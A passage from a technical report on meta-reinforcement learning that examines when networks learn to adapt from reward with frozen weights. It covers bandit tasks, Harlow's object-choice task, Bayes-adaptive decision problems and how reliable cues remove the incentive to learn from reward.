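Wang and colleagues designed a bandit with 11 arms in which the agent has to give up reward to get information. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays the target's number divided by ten, which ranges from 0.1 to 1, so a payout of 0.2 means that the second arm is the target. Each episode lasts five trials, and the target changes from episode to episode.

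On the first trial, the eleventh arm has an expected reward of 0.55 and each of the others 1.4, so an agent that pulls the eleventh arm for its information gives up 0.85 in expected reward. The table below compares the expected reward on each trial for this agent and for one that tries the other arms in turn until it finds the target.

| First choice | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Total |
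|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative arm | 0.55 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.55 |
| One of the other ten | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 11.0 |

The trained agent learned the better strategy of pulling the informative arm once and then pulling the target on the remaining trials. Thompson sampling didn't use this strategy, even when it had the true distribution of bandits, because it always picks an arm that would be best in some plausible bandit, and the informative arm is never the best. UCB did worse still because it tries every arm once, even after it has found the target.

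This is good evidence that training on total reward can produce exploration even when exploring lowers the immediate reward. It is weaker evidence of learning from reward in general. The informative arm was the same in every episode, so the network could store its first move in its weights. To make learning easier, Wang and colleagues also encoded the reward so that each possible payout switched on a different input. After the first pull, the network only had to translate a code into an arm. The task therefore resembles a T-maze in which the agent must make a detour to read the sign, except that here the sign is a reward.

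Early in training, pulling the informative arm only lowers an agent's reward, because the network can't yet use the information. Wang and colleagues' agents still learned to pull it, but *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes bandits on which this drop in reward trains agents to avoid exploring.

### Payout rates that change

In Wang and colleagues' restless bandit, the payout rates changed during the episode, often in some episodes and rarely in others. The agent could tell which type of episode it was in only from the pattern of rewards. Unlike in the usual set-up, the parameter that stayed fixed for the episode was the volatility, or how often the rates changed, rather than the rates themselves.

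High volatility makes old outcomes less useful. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning, shows what an agent should adjust. It keeps an estimate V of an arm's payout and updates it after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α determines how quickly the estimate follows new outcomes. At α = 0.5, the latest outcome has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. A higher α suits a volatile episode, and a lower one suits a stable episode, where averaging over many outcomes gives a better estimate.

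The trained network had lower regret than Thompson sampling, UCB and a Rescorla–Wagner agent with the best fixed learning rate (α = 0.5). To see whether the network was adjusting its learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted Rescorla–Wagner models to its choices in blocks of ten episodes. Models in which α could vary between blocks fitted better than models with a fixed α, and the estimated α was higher in volatile blocks. The same analysis of the fixed Rescorla–Wagner agent found no such variation, so the analysis didn't create the effect. The fitted rule describes the network's choices, but the network may compute them in some other way. Allowing for unexplained choices improved the fit further, which suggests that the network's behaviour was not exactly Rescorla–Wagner.

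The 2018 study repeated this with a task that neuroscientists had given to people. In each 200-trial episode, the payout rates were stable for 100 trials and switched every 25 trials for the other 100. After 40,000 training episodes, the network's estimated learning rate was higher in the volatile periods, as it was for the people. Wang and colleagues show results from eight separate training runs, which is better evidence of reliability than a selection of the best five in a hundred. However, they had slightly adjusted the training settings so that the networks learned the tasks robustly.

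They also point out that the network's learning rates within an episode were orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the learning rate used to train its weights. But the two rates have different units, since one scales changes to an estimated payout and the other scales changes to connection strengths. The frozen weights are stronger evidence that the fast adjustment happened in the memory state.

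Another experiment from 2018 tested payout rates that the network had never met. Here an arm became more likely to pay the longer the agent left it alone. If p₀ is an arm's baseline rate and n the number of trials since the agent last chose it, the chance of a payout is

1 − (1 − p₀)^{n+1}.

An arm with a baseline of 10% reaches about 47% after five trials, so even a poor arm is worth choosing occasionally. Monkeys in a similar experiment divided their choices between two targets roughly in proportion to the rewards each had yielded, and the network did the same. Wang and colleagues had excluded baselines of 10–20% and 30–40% from training, but the network behaved the same way in those ranges, so it probably hadn't simply memorised a response for each bandit it had seen. However, the excluded values lay between values used in training, so the test went only slightly beyond what the network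 had trained on.

### RL² with more arms and longer episodes

Duan and colleagues tested bandits with up to 50 arms and 500 pulls. They drew each arm's payout rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and trained a network with 256 GRU units for each combination of arms and pulls. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new bandits. The greedy strategy always picks the arm with the best record so far.

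| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
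| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 pulls per episode, RL² scored at least as well as every other strategy, but the greedy strategy was almost as good. A high score in such short episodes therefore shows that the network uses its rewards, but not that it explores. With 100 pulls, the greedy strategy fell clearly behind while RL² stayed close to the best algorithms, which is better evidence that RL² balances exploring and exploiting.

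RL² fell behind the Gittins index when the episode was long. With 500 pulls and 50 arms, it achieved about 88% of the index's gain over random play. Duan and colleagues tested whether the network was too limited for this task by training the same type of network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins index. This network matched the index's score on new bandits, so it could carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. The difficulty lay in training rather than memory, as it did with the long corridors in cue tasks.

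The same pattern appeared in random decision problems with ten states and five actions. RL² beat every hand-designed method when it had 10 rounds to learn a problem (156.2 against 150.2 for the next best), but fell behind the best of them when it had 100 (1,913.7 against 1,973.9).

Duan and colleagues also trained agents to find a target in a small three-dimensional maze and then find it again from the start. The average successful path fell from 52.4 steps on the first visit to 39.1 on the second. These numbers come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random initial weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. The agent can see the target, so, as in Memory Maze, it could improve on the second visit without using its rewards.

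### Later bandit agents

More recent experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on LSTMs or on one training algorithm. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* (van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte, 2024) describes networks with a single gate per memory unit and a learning rule that uses only information available at each connection. These networks learned an effective strategy for a bandit in which the better and worse options swap.

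A transformer can learn to adapt in the same way. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, to predict the value of each arm of a three-armed bandit, using records of random pulls. After every round, the payout rates changed with probability 1/n, so each bandit lasted n rounds on average. The scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an agent that knows the best arm gets 1. ε-greedy is the greedy strategy with occasional random choices.

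| Average rounds per bandit | ε-greedy | Thompson | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges only if the task repeats, but the table doesn't quite establish this. When every round brings a new bandit, past rewards are useless, so even a perfect learner would score zero, and Thompson sampling scored roughly that. A more informative test would give the agent trained on one-round bandits one that lasts for many rounds.

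Their memory experiment is cleaner because the task stays the same. With bandits that lasted 30 rounds on average, the transformer scored 0.79 with a context of 256 tokens (the units in which it reads its history), 0.55 with 64, and −0.05 with 32. Increasing the context from 256 to 1,024 tokens didn't help, as the score was 0.70.

Rentschler and Roberts also trained an agent to maximise only the reward of the current round. It still explored the bandit and scored about as well as before. Its choices depended on the long, irregular record in its context, so they were close to random at first and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. They call this a pseudo-Thompson sampling effect. Exploration in a simple bandit therefore doesn't prove that training taught the agent to value information. This kind of exploration wouldn't help in Wang and colleagues' 11-armed bandit, where an agent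 that maximised only its immediate reward would never have a reason to choose an arm with an expected reward of 0.55 over one with 1.4. In a small gridworld with a hidden layout, however, counting future rounds raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls and tested them on bandits with 300 pulls. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had pulled each arm and that arm's average reward. The model therefore only had to act on these figures, not remember or add up its rewards.

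Before this training, the model could already learn from reward to some extent. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, the seven-billion-parameter version chose the best arm on 63% of the 300 pulls, where guessing would give 20%. Reinforcement learning on the bandit's own rewards raised this to 80%, about the same as UCB (81%) and Thompson sampling (79%). Wang and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had no such ability before training. A three-billion-parameter version of the model failed to improve when its training score measured how good each chosen arm really was, but it did learn when Chen and colleagues rewarded it for copying UCB.

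Chen and colleagues also counted the episodes in which an agent never chose the best arm after the halfway point, which the averages don't show. Out of 64 episodes, the model trained on bandit rewards had 3, the one trained to copy UCB had 6, and the untrained model had none. They conclude that training makes the models greedier and more likely to give up on the best arm too early. The evidence is weak for the model trained on bandit rewards, since UCB also had 3 such episodes and the greedy strategy had 16. The untrained model had none partly because it played worse. It chose the arm with the best average only 65% of the time, so it kept returning to all of them.

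## What do object-choice tasks modelled on Harlow's monkeys show?

A bandit agent sees only its own past actions and rewards, but the monkeys in an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow reported in 1949 could also see the objects they were choosing between. Harlow showed a monkey a tray with two different objects, each covering a small well, and put food in one of the wells. The monkey moved one object and kept any food it found. Harlow then hid the tray, shuffled the objects between left and right, and offered them again. For a fixed number of trials, the food was always under the same object, whichever side it was on. Then he switched to two new objects. In this task, an episode is the whole run of trials with one pair, and the task parameter is which object covers the food.

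Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, gives Harlow's figures. The monkeys worked through 344 pairs of objects. Their first choice in each pair was a guess, because nothing about a new object showed whether it covered food. On the first eight pairs, they chose correctly on 52% of second trials and then improved gradually, while on the last 112 they were right on over 90% of second trials. *Structure learning in action* puts Harlow's second-trial figure for later pairs higher, at over 95%. The pattern also appears in the more recent *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, where three monkeys chose correctly 50–53% of the time on the first run through a set of problems and 80–92% on the second.

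### What the monkeys learned

Medin reviews evidence against the theory that food simply strengthened the monkeys' habit of picking whatever had just produced it. Early in training, monkeys did better after finding food on their first choice than after finding an empty well, as the theory predicts. Later, the reverse was usually true. Harlow noticed that they sometimes switched objects after a success, and suggested that they were exploring the alternative. Medin still doubts that the monkeys needed an abstract rule, and thinks they may have generalised from old objects to new ones.

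The kind of practice also mattered. In one experiment that Medin describes, 2,000 trials on six fixed problems gave monkeys no advantage on new pairs. In another, monkeys practised with only four objects, but in all 12 combinations of a right and a wrong object, so each object was right in some problems and wrong in others. These monkeys did very well on new pairs immediately, as did chimpanzees that had practised on a single problem whose answer kept reversing.

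These results suggest that changing which object is correct matters more than using many objects. If the correct object never changes, an animal can memorise it. But variety also seems to help. In a further experiment, seven of every ten practice problems used familiar pairs, and for one group of monkeys the correct object in those pairs was reassigned at random. That group later did worse on new pairs than monkeys that had practised only on new pairs.

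Researchers can't freeze a monkey's synapses, so these experiments don't show where the animals stored what they learned within an episode. Harlow doubted that his monkeys would remember old pairs of objects, but in later studies monkeys chose almost perfectly a day after as few as six trials on a pair.

### The same task with photographs

Wang and colleagues adapted the task for recurrent networks in 2016. The network receives part of a simulated screen as an 84×84-pixel image, and its actions turn its view left or right. It first centres its view on a small cross, which earns a reward of 0.2. Two photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, then appear to the left and right, and the network chooses one by turning until that photograph is in the centre. The correct photograph gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. Both then disappear, and the cross returns. An episode has up to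 ten trials with the same two photographs, which swap sides at random.

Wang and colleagues trained the networks as they had for bandits, with the last action and reward among the inputs. They drew the training photographs from a set of 1,000, then froze the weights and tested the networks on 1,000 other photographs. Successfully trained networks always chose the right photograph from the second trial on, whichever one they had picked first.

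A high average score alone would not have shown this. Over ten trials, an agent that guesses earns 0 on average from the photographs. A perfect agent earns 9, because its first choice averages 0 and each of the other nine earns 1. Now consider an agent that stays with a winning photograph but picks at random after a loss. Its chance of being right on trial k is

1 − (1/2)^k,

so it averages about 8. This agent comes close to a perfect score without having learned that a loss on one photograph means the other is right. Training therefore gives a strong incentive to learn from wins and a much weaker one to learn fully from losses.

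Wang and colleagues searched for good training settings and then varied only the random seed. With the best settings, 43% of seeds reached the maximum score when the network had two stacked LSTMs, and 26% did with a single LSTM. Since only the seed differed between runs of the same network, the training itself was unreliable. In their bandit experiment, poor settings could have explained the weaker runs.

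This is evidence against the claim that hidden-parameter tasks reliably produce agents that adapt. However, the other 57% of stacked networks did not necessarily fail to adapt. A network could miss the maximum because it aimed its view badly, or because it learned from wins but not from losses.

### Visible objects, hidden values

Although the photographs are in full view, this is a hidden-parameter task because nothing the agent sees depends on the task parameter, which is the identity of the winning photograph. Wang and colleagues chose the winner at random, so each photograph has a probability of one half of being right, and looking at them doesn't change that. The first outcome moves the probability to 1 or 0. Both photographs disappear after any choice, so the agent can learn the outcome only from the reward input.

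In a 2023 paper on generating tasks, Miconi writes a version of Harlow's task as a POMDP with one state for the good object and one for the bad object. The objects appear one at a time, and the agent selects or ignores each. In every episode, the agent is rewarded for selecting the good object and ignoring the bad one. Only the appearance of each state changes between episodes. The agent can recognize a state it has already visited, but it needs the reward to work out which of the two states it is. In Miconi's T-maze, the two signs also get a new appearance in each episode, so the agent has to learn from reward whether a sign means left or right.

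If the same two photographs appeared in every episode, the network's weights could store a response to each outcome, such as "if the dog won, choose the dog". This is much harder with 1,000 training photographs, which form 499,500 possible pairs. The test photographs are not among those 1,000, so to succeed at test the network needs a rule that works for unfamiliar pictures. It has to connect the outcome with the picture it chose, then recognise the pictures when they return, possibly on the other side.

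Wang and colleagues report that the same kind of network also solved a harder variant, in which one photograph appeared on every trial and the other was always new. The recurring photograph was always right in some episodes and always wrong in others. An agent cannot solve this variant just by remembering a winning picture, because the right choice may be a picture it has never seen. Medin cites a similar ability in monkeys, which could learn to choose a new object over one they had seen on the first trial.

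### When someone else makes the first choice

The two possible first choices in Harlow's task are equally informative, so the learner doesn't have to make the first choice itself. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021) describes a version with two trials per episode and the same two objects, A and B, throughout. On the first trial, the experimenter uncovers one object at random while the monkey watches. The monkey then chooses on the second trial.

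| Experimenter uncovers | Food there? | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | A |
| A | no | B |
| B | yes | B |
| B | no | A |

Miconi shows that this version is equivalent to delayed match-to-sample, a standard memory task in which an animal sees two stimuli in succession and reports whether they are the same. If we code object A and food as 1, and object B and an empty well as 0, the right choice is 1 when the two observations match and 0 when they don't.

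Under the definitions used here, letting the experimenter choose first turns a hidden-parameter task into a cue task. Together, the monkey's two observations reveal the task parameter, so it can choose correctly without using any reward of its own. Miconi concedes that such simple tasks arguably involve "learning to memorize" rather than "learning to learn", but considers the difference largely quantitative. This seems right for memory and inference, since both versions require almost the same amount of each. But the demonstration, like the sign in the maze, removes the agent's need to use its own rewards.

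Monkeys can learn from watching others choose as well as from their own choices. In some conditions of the macaque experiment, the monkey watched other agents make the first choices and still chose better than chance on the second run.

The comparison also shows that Harlow's task, like the maze without a sign, requires little of an agent that learns from reward, because the outcome of a single choice, whether right or wrong, reveals the answer.

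Miconi also ran an experiment that resembles the monkeys' long practice more closely, because the network had to learn the task itself from reward. There are 16 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer to two yes-or-no stimuli. Miconi evolved small networks on 14 of them, leaving out match-to-sample and its opposite. Each network had 400 trials on one rule, and its connections changed after every trial in response to reward. After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn match-to-sample from reward.

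When Miconi switched off the changes to the connections, evolution failed to produce networks that could learn even the 14 training rules, and doubling the number of neurons didn't help. These networks still received their errors as an input, so in principle they could have worked out the rule in their activations. Miconi suggests that they were too simple to remember the stimuli within a trial and also learn the rule across trials. The result may not carry over to larger networks or to reinforcement learning, but it is another case where hiding a task parameter, here the rule, was not enough to produce networks that adapt with frozen weights.

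### Simpler versions for smaller networks

To make the task easier to study, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021) replaced the photographs with symbolic objects in *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*. They placed the objects on a ring of 16 cells, eight of which the agent could see at a time. They used 80 objects for training and 20 for testing, with six trials per episode, and took the rewards from Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex. Some pairs of objects recurred with a label, and the network had an extra long-term memory for them, so its first choices could be better than chance.

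AlKhamissi and colleagues found that silencing one group of neurons lowered first-trial performance on familiar pairs by 30% but had little effect on how quickly the agent found the central cross. These neurons therefore seem to have stored which object was rewarded, while others stored how to do the task. The analysis covers the best 30 of 50 training runs, so, like the best bandit runs, it gives little evidence of how often training succeeds.

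Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, trained a network of only 20 neurons that solved a one-dimensional version of the task perfectly. Over five trials, the agent chose between two values, one rewarded and the other penalized. The network changed its own connections at every step using a rule fixed by training, so the connections served as its memory. They changed most when the agent received a reward or a penalty. In one episode that Chalvidal and colleagues examined, a wrong first choice changed the connections so that the agent chose differently afterwards. In another, its preference stayed the same throughout.

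Simplifying the network's update rule made it perform worse, so the result depended on more than the number of neurons. Even so, 20 neurons were enough to learn from a single outcome, while Wang and colleagues' stacked network had 320 LSTM units and fell short with more than half of its seeds. A lack of memory capacity therefore probably does not explain the shortfall. Their version could have been harder to train because the agent had to recognise photographs, control its view and remember an outcome over the many steps between choices.

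## Why does hiding the task parameter make learning from reward pay?

Bandits and object-choice tasks have produced networks that learn from reward with frozen weights, though not in every training run. Two lists of conditions are supposed to explain why. The first is attributed to Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind and a co-author of the 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex. Its three conditions are that the network has a memory, that reinforcement learning trains its weights, and that training consists of a series of related tasks. Conjecture's list of four ingredients also includes memory and a distribution of tasks, and adds that the agent's observations must correlate with reward and with its past actions.

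The ten-visit T-maze with a sign can meet every condition on both lists, for instance if an LSTM is trained by reinforcement learning and receives its last action and reward as inputs. But the agent can still get a perfect score just by remembering the sign, so training gives it no incentive to use its rewards.

The explanation of what each ingredient contributes is also a conjecture. Observations that correlate with reward let the agent recognise that it is getting closer to a valuable state, and observations that correlate with its actions let it judge whether those actions brought it there. To judge this, the agent has to represent the variables that define its current task, since a state that is valuable in one task may be worthless in another. Memory then lets the agent refine this representation over time. This last step doesn't happen in the signed maze, where the agent has to represent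 the side of the food but reads it from the sign at once and has nothing left to refine.

The requirement that training cover a distribution of tasks is easy to meet. Conjecture points out that even a single maze counts as a distribution if the agent starts from random positions or sometimes acts at random. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that even one unchanging source of data can be enough. An agent with finite memory must keep returning to some memory state. Each stretch between two returns then works like an episode, and the source's state at the start works like the episode's task parameter.

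Variety this common can't explain why some agents adapt and others don't. Much of it is also visible. For example, an agent that starts on a random square can often see where it is, without needing rewards to find out.

### What a reward adds to the sign

Let z be the task parameter and h_t the agent's history up to step t. The belief b_t(z) is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to z after that history. When the agent takes action a_t and receives reward r_t, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

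b_{t+1}(z) = b_t(z) · P(r_t | z, h_t, a_t) / Σ_{z′} b_t(z′) · P(r_t | z′, h_t, a_t).

Each possible value of z gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the reward. (Other observations change the belief in the same way.)

If the sign is always right, the first observation o_1 sets the belief to 1 for one side and 0 for the other. Multiplying zero by anything gives zero, so no later reward can change this belief. In the notation of information theory,

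I(z; r_1, …, r_t | o_1) = 0,

which means that the rewards carry no information about z for an agent that already knows o_1.

Rewards in the signed maze still correlate with the task parameter, since finding food at the end of the left arm shows for certain that the food is on the left. The maze therefore meets the conditions about correlation, but the agent gains nothing from the correlation because it already knows the food's location from the sign.

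Once the agent knows the task parameter z, the best policy only has to map each pair of z and current observation to an action. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) call training multi-task reinforcement learning when the agent always has a true description of its task. They regard it as an easier version of meta-RL, since the agent doesn't have to explore to get data or learn the task from it. A cue task is multi-task learning with a memory requirement, because the description appears once and then disappears.

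In one of their examples, the goal lies somewhere on a circle around the agent's starting point. An agent that knows the goal's coordinates walks straight to it, while one that doesn't spends most of its effort searching the circumference. Giving the first agent an estimate of the goal would not make it search like the second. Its initial estimate might be the centre of the circle, which was never a goal in training, so nothing determines how it would behave. An agent trained with a cue may be equally unprepared for an episode without one.

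A cue may reveal only part of what the agent needs to know. Beck and colleagues note that an agent needs to identify only the differences between tasks that change the best policy. If the sign shows which side the food is on and the ceiling's colour also varies between episodes, the agent can ignore the colour. But if one of two routes to the food is blocked in each episode and the sign doesn't show which, the agent still has something to learn from experience, even though the sign is always right about the side.

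Conjecture's own description of a meta-RL agent leads to the same conclusion about cues. A footnote in the post says that training makes the agent's policy approximate

P(a_t | h_t) = ∫ P(a_t | ψ, h_t) P(ψ | h_t) dψ,

where ψ is the set of hidden task parameters. The first factor is the best policy for a known task, and the second is the belief. When a cue fixes ψ, the belief puts all its weight on one value and the integral reduces to the best policy for that value. No averaging over possible tasks remains, and neither does any reason to update the weights of the average.

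However, the formula is not quite right for agents trained on reward. The post takes it from Ortega and colleagues, who derive it for agents that learn to imitate an expert on each task. Those agents carry out Thompson sampling, which can earn less than the best possible reward. The formula doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' agent for the 11-armed bandit, which learned to pull an informative arm that Thompson sampling never chooses.

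### Acting on a belief

When no sign identifies the task, the agent's belief about the task changes during the episode, and its actions should change too. Beck and colleagues describe this as a POMDP whose hidden state combines the task's identity with the agent's state within it. The agent observes its state, its last action and its last reward. Other POMDPs usually leave the reward out of the observation.

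The agent can choose the best action without storing its whole history. It needs only the current state and its belief over tasks, which together are a sufficient statistic: they retain everything in the history that could affect a future choice. In the bandits where one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, each pull is evidence for left or right, and only the difference between the two counts matters. Ten pulls can produce 1,024 sequences of evidence but only 11 different values of that difference.

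A decision problem of this kind is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) build one by adding the agent's belief to the state of an ordinary decision problem with unknown rewards and transitions. Each state is then a pair (s, b), where s is the agent's situation and b is its belief about which task it faces. The reward for an action is its average over possible tasks, weighted by that belief. After each step, the environment determines the next s, and the agent updates b by Bayes' rule. The agent maximises its total reward over a horizon that can span many rounds of the same task.

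The new problem has no hidden state, since the agent knows its own belief. An action now also changes what the agent will believe when it next chooses.

The unsigned maze has a particularly simple BAMDP. Let b be the probability that the food is on the left, let n be the number of visits remaining, and let food be worth 1. The best achievable expected reward is

V_n(b) = max(b, 1 − b) + n − 1.

The agent takes the more probable side on the next visit and finds food there with probability max(b, 1 − b). The outcome changes the belief to 0 or 1, so the agent succeeds on all the remaining visits. In the signed maze, the belief is already 0 or 1 before the first turn, so it never changes and V_n = n. The problem then splits into two ordinary mazes, one for each sign.

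A Bayes-optimal policy, meaning one that solves the BAMDP, explores only to the extent that exploring raises the total reward within the horizon. It generally collects less reward than a policy that knows the task from the start, because it has to use some of its time to find out what the task is. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, who has to brake a few times to find out how slippery it is and so loses time on the first run.

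Zintgraf and colleagues measured this loss in a gridworld with a hidden goal. The agent had six rounds of 15 steps and returned to its starting position after each. The Bayes-optimal agent systematically searches the squares that could contain the goal and rules out each one it visits without finding it. From the second round on, it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. Thompson sampling took until the sixth round to do as well, because it repeatedly picks a possible goal and walks there, revisiting squares on the way. Their trained agent matched the agent that knew the goal from the third round on, averaged over 20 seeds. Its network had learned to form beliefs by predicting future observations and rewards, and its policy took the belief as an input.

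Most agents in the earlier experiments had no such component and were not given Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues explain that training can still move a network towards the right response because the network sees only the history. Training therefore averages over all the episodes that share a history, and these episodes contain the possible tasks in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives.

In 1,000 training episodes of the 75%/25% bandit where the agent pulls the left arm first, left is the better arm in about 500. The first pull is rewarded in about 375 of those 500 episodes and in about 125 of the other 500. Left is therefore the better arm in about 75% of the episodes that begin with a reward. On average, staying with left earns more reward after a rewarded first pull, and switching earns more after a miss. Training strengthens the choice that earns more in each case, so the network learns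 to respond differently to the two outcomes without anyone computing a probability.

In the signed maze, the sign already sorts the episodes by where the food is. The food is on the left in every episode that begins with a "left" sign, so the best response in these episodes is the same whatever the agent found on its first visit. Training therefore doesn't teach the agent to respond differently depending on what it found.

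Ortega and colleagues describe hiding the task's identity as "forcing" the network to use its past experience. For agents that act, that experience need not include reward. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) describes the agent updating its belief in two stages, first on what it observes next and then on the reward. If the observation already gives the agent the information it needs, as when an agent in Memory Maze sees an object it was looking for, the reward adds nothing. Learning from reward helps when the reward contains information that the observations lack and arrives early enough to improve a later choice.

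### How much adaptation is worth

In real tasks, a cue can be partly reliable. A worked example, devised for this report, shows how the value of adaptation changes with the cue's reliability. An agent visits a T-maze N times, and the food stays in the same arm throughout. A sign points to that arm with probability q, the cue reliability. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it chooses the arm with food and 0 otherwise.

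An agent that always follows the sign earns N when the sign is right and nothing when it is wrong, so its expected reward is Nq. An agent that adapts follows the sign on the first visit and earns q on average. It then knows the correct side and earns 1 on each of the other N − 1 visits, for a total of q + N − 1. The difference is

(q + N − 1) − Nq = (N − 1)(1 − q).

| Cue reliability q | 1 visit | 2 visits | 10 visits | 100 visits |
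|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (says nothing) | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain from learning from reward is the number of visits on which the agent could use what it has learned, multiplied by the probability that the sign was wrong. An agent with only one visit gains nothing from adapting, even if there is no sign, so hiding the task parameter makes learning from reward useful only if the agent can act again.

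With q = 0.9 and ten visits, the sign is right in nine episodes out of ten, and in those the two agents behave identically. The adaptive agent does better only in the remaining episode, where it earns 9 and the other earns 0. During training, the network therefore gets few chances to learn what to do when the sign is wrong. The calculation doesn't show whether those chances are enough, which would need experiments with partly reliable cues.

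The rewards in most bandits are noisier than this. Suppose the correct arm contains food 80% of the time and the other arm 20%. Finding food on the cued side is four times as likely when the cue is right as when it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that the cue is right by 4. Finding that side empty divides those odds by 4. The effects are reversed on the other side.

A cue that is right 90% of the time starts the odds at 9:1 in its favour. Each failure on the cued side divides the odds by 4. The first reduces them to 9:4, which still favours the cue, and the second to 9:16, so the agent should switch. A cue that is right 99% of the time takes four failures in a row to overturn. If the cue is always right, the odds start infinite and stay infinite however often they are divided by 4, so an agent that trusts the cue should treat every failure as bad luck.

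The next table gives expected rewards for ten visits. The adaptive agent always chooses the arm it believes is better, which is the best it can do here because both arms are equally informative.

| Cue reliability q | Failures in a row before switching | Always follow the cue | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.00 | 7.21 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 7.40 | 7.72 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 7.94 | 7.96 |
| 1 | never | 8.00 | 8.00 |

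Noise in the rewards lowers the value of adapting from 4.5 to about 2.2 when the cue is uninformative, and from 0.9 to about 0.3 when it is right 90% of the time. Noise also makes adapting more complicated, because the agent has to weigh several outcomes against the cue. When the cue is strong and the rewards are noisy, the agent therefore has little incentive to learn this more difficult behaviour during training.

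They can also remove the incentive to learn from reward entirely. If the cue is 90% reliable and there are only two visits, a failure on the first visit lowers the agent's confidence to 69% but doesn't change its best choice on the second. Learning from its rewards therefore doesn't help the agent earn more, even though it is uncertain and the rewards are informative.

### The same problem in supervised learning

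The information argument predicts what training will do with a perfect cue, and some of the best evidence for this prediction comes from supervised meta-learning, where the network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. Each task is a small dataset. The network receives a few labelled examples from it and then has to label new inputs.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, describe how this can go wrong. If the network can tell from a new input which task it belongs to, it can ignore the examples and still do well in training. They call this the memorization problem. In its complete form,

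I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where ŷ is the network's answer, D the examples, x the new input and θ the trained weights. The answer doesn't depend on the examples at all. The equation resembles the one for the signed maze, but it describes what the network does, while the earlier one describes what the task requires.

Their simplest experiment used sine curves. Each task was a curve with one of 20 heights, and the network had to predict points on the curve after seeing a few others. They tested two methods, MAML and the conditional neural process (CNP). MAML adjusts the network's weights with gradient steps on the examples. A CNP condenses the examples into a summary and gives it to a predictor whose weights don't change, so it is more like an agent with a memory state than MAML is.

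Both methods solved the problem easily. Yin and colleagues then added a code for the height of the curve to the input, and both methods stopped using the examples. At test, the curves could have any height in the range and the code was random, like a false sign in the maze. The CNP's mean squared error was about 0.9, but it fell to about 0.1 when they penalised the network during training for relying on information from the input or the weights, which pushed it to use the examples.

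This is close to a controlled comparison of the two designs, because the networks and the curves stayed the same and only the cue, a code supplied with every input, was new. A network could also have done well in training by using the examples, which contained nearly the same information, but the trained networks relied on the code. This supports the claim that cues prevent adaptation, though the experiment involved no rewards and the networks didn't have to remember the cue.

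In a second experiment, the network saw pictures of an object and had to judge how far it had been turned from a standard position, which was different for every object. With only 50 training objects, a network could memorise all the standard positions and recognise each object from its picture. Yin and colleagues found that networks either memorised completely or learned to use the examples, depending partly on their random initial weights. The networks that memorised had lower training error but failed on new objects.

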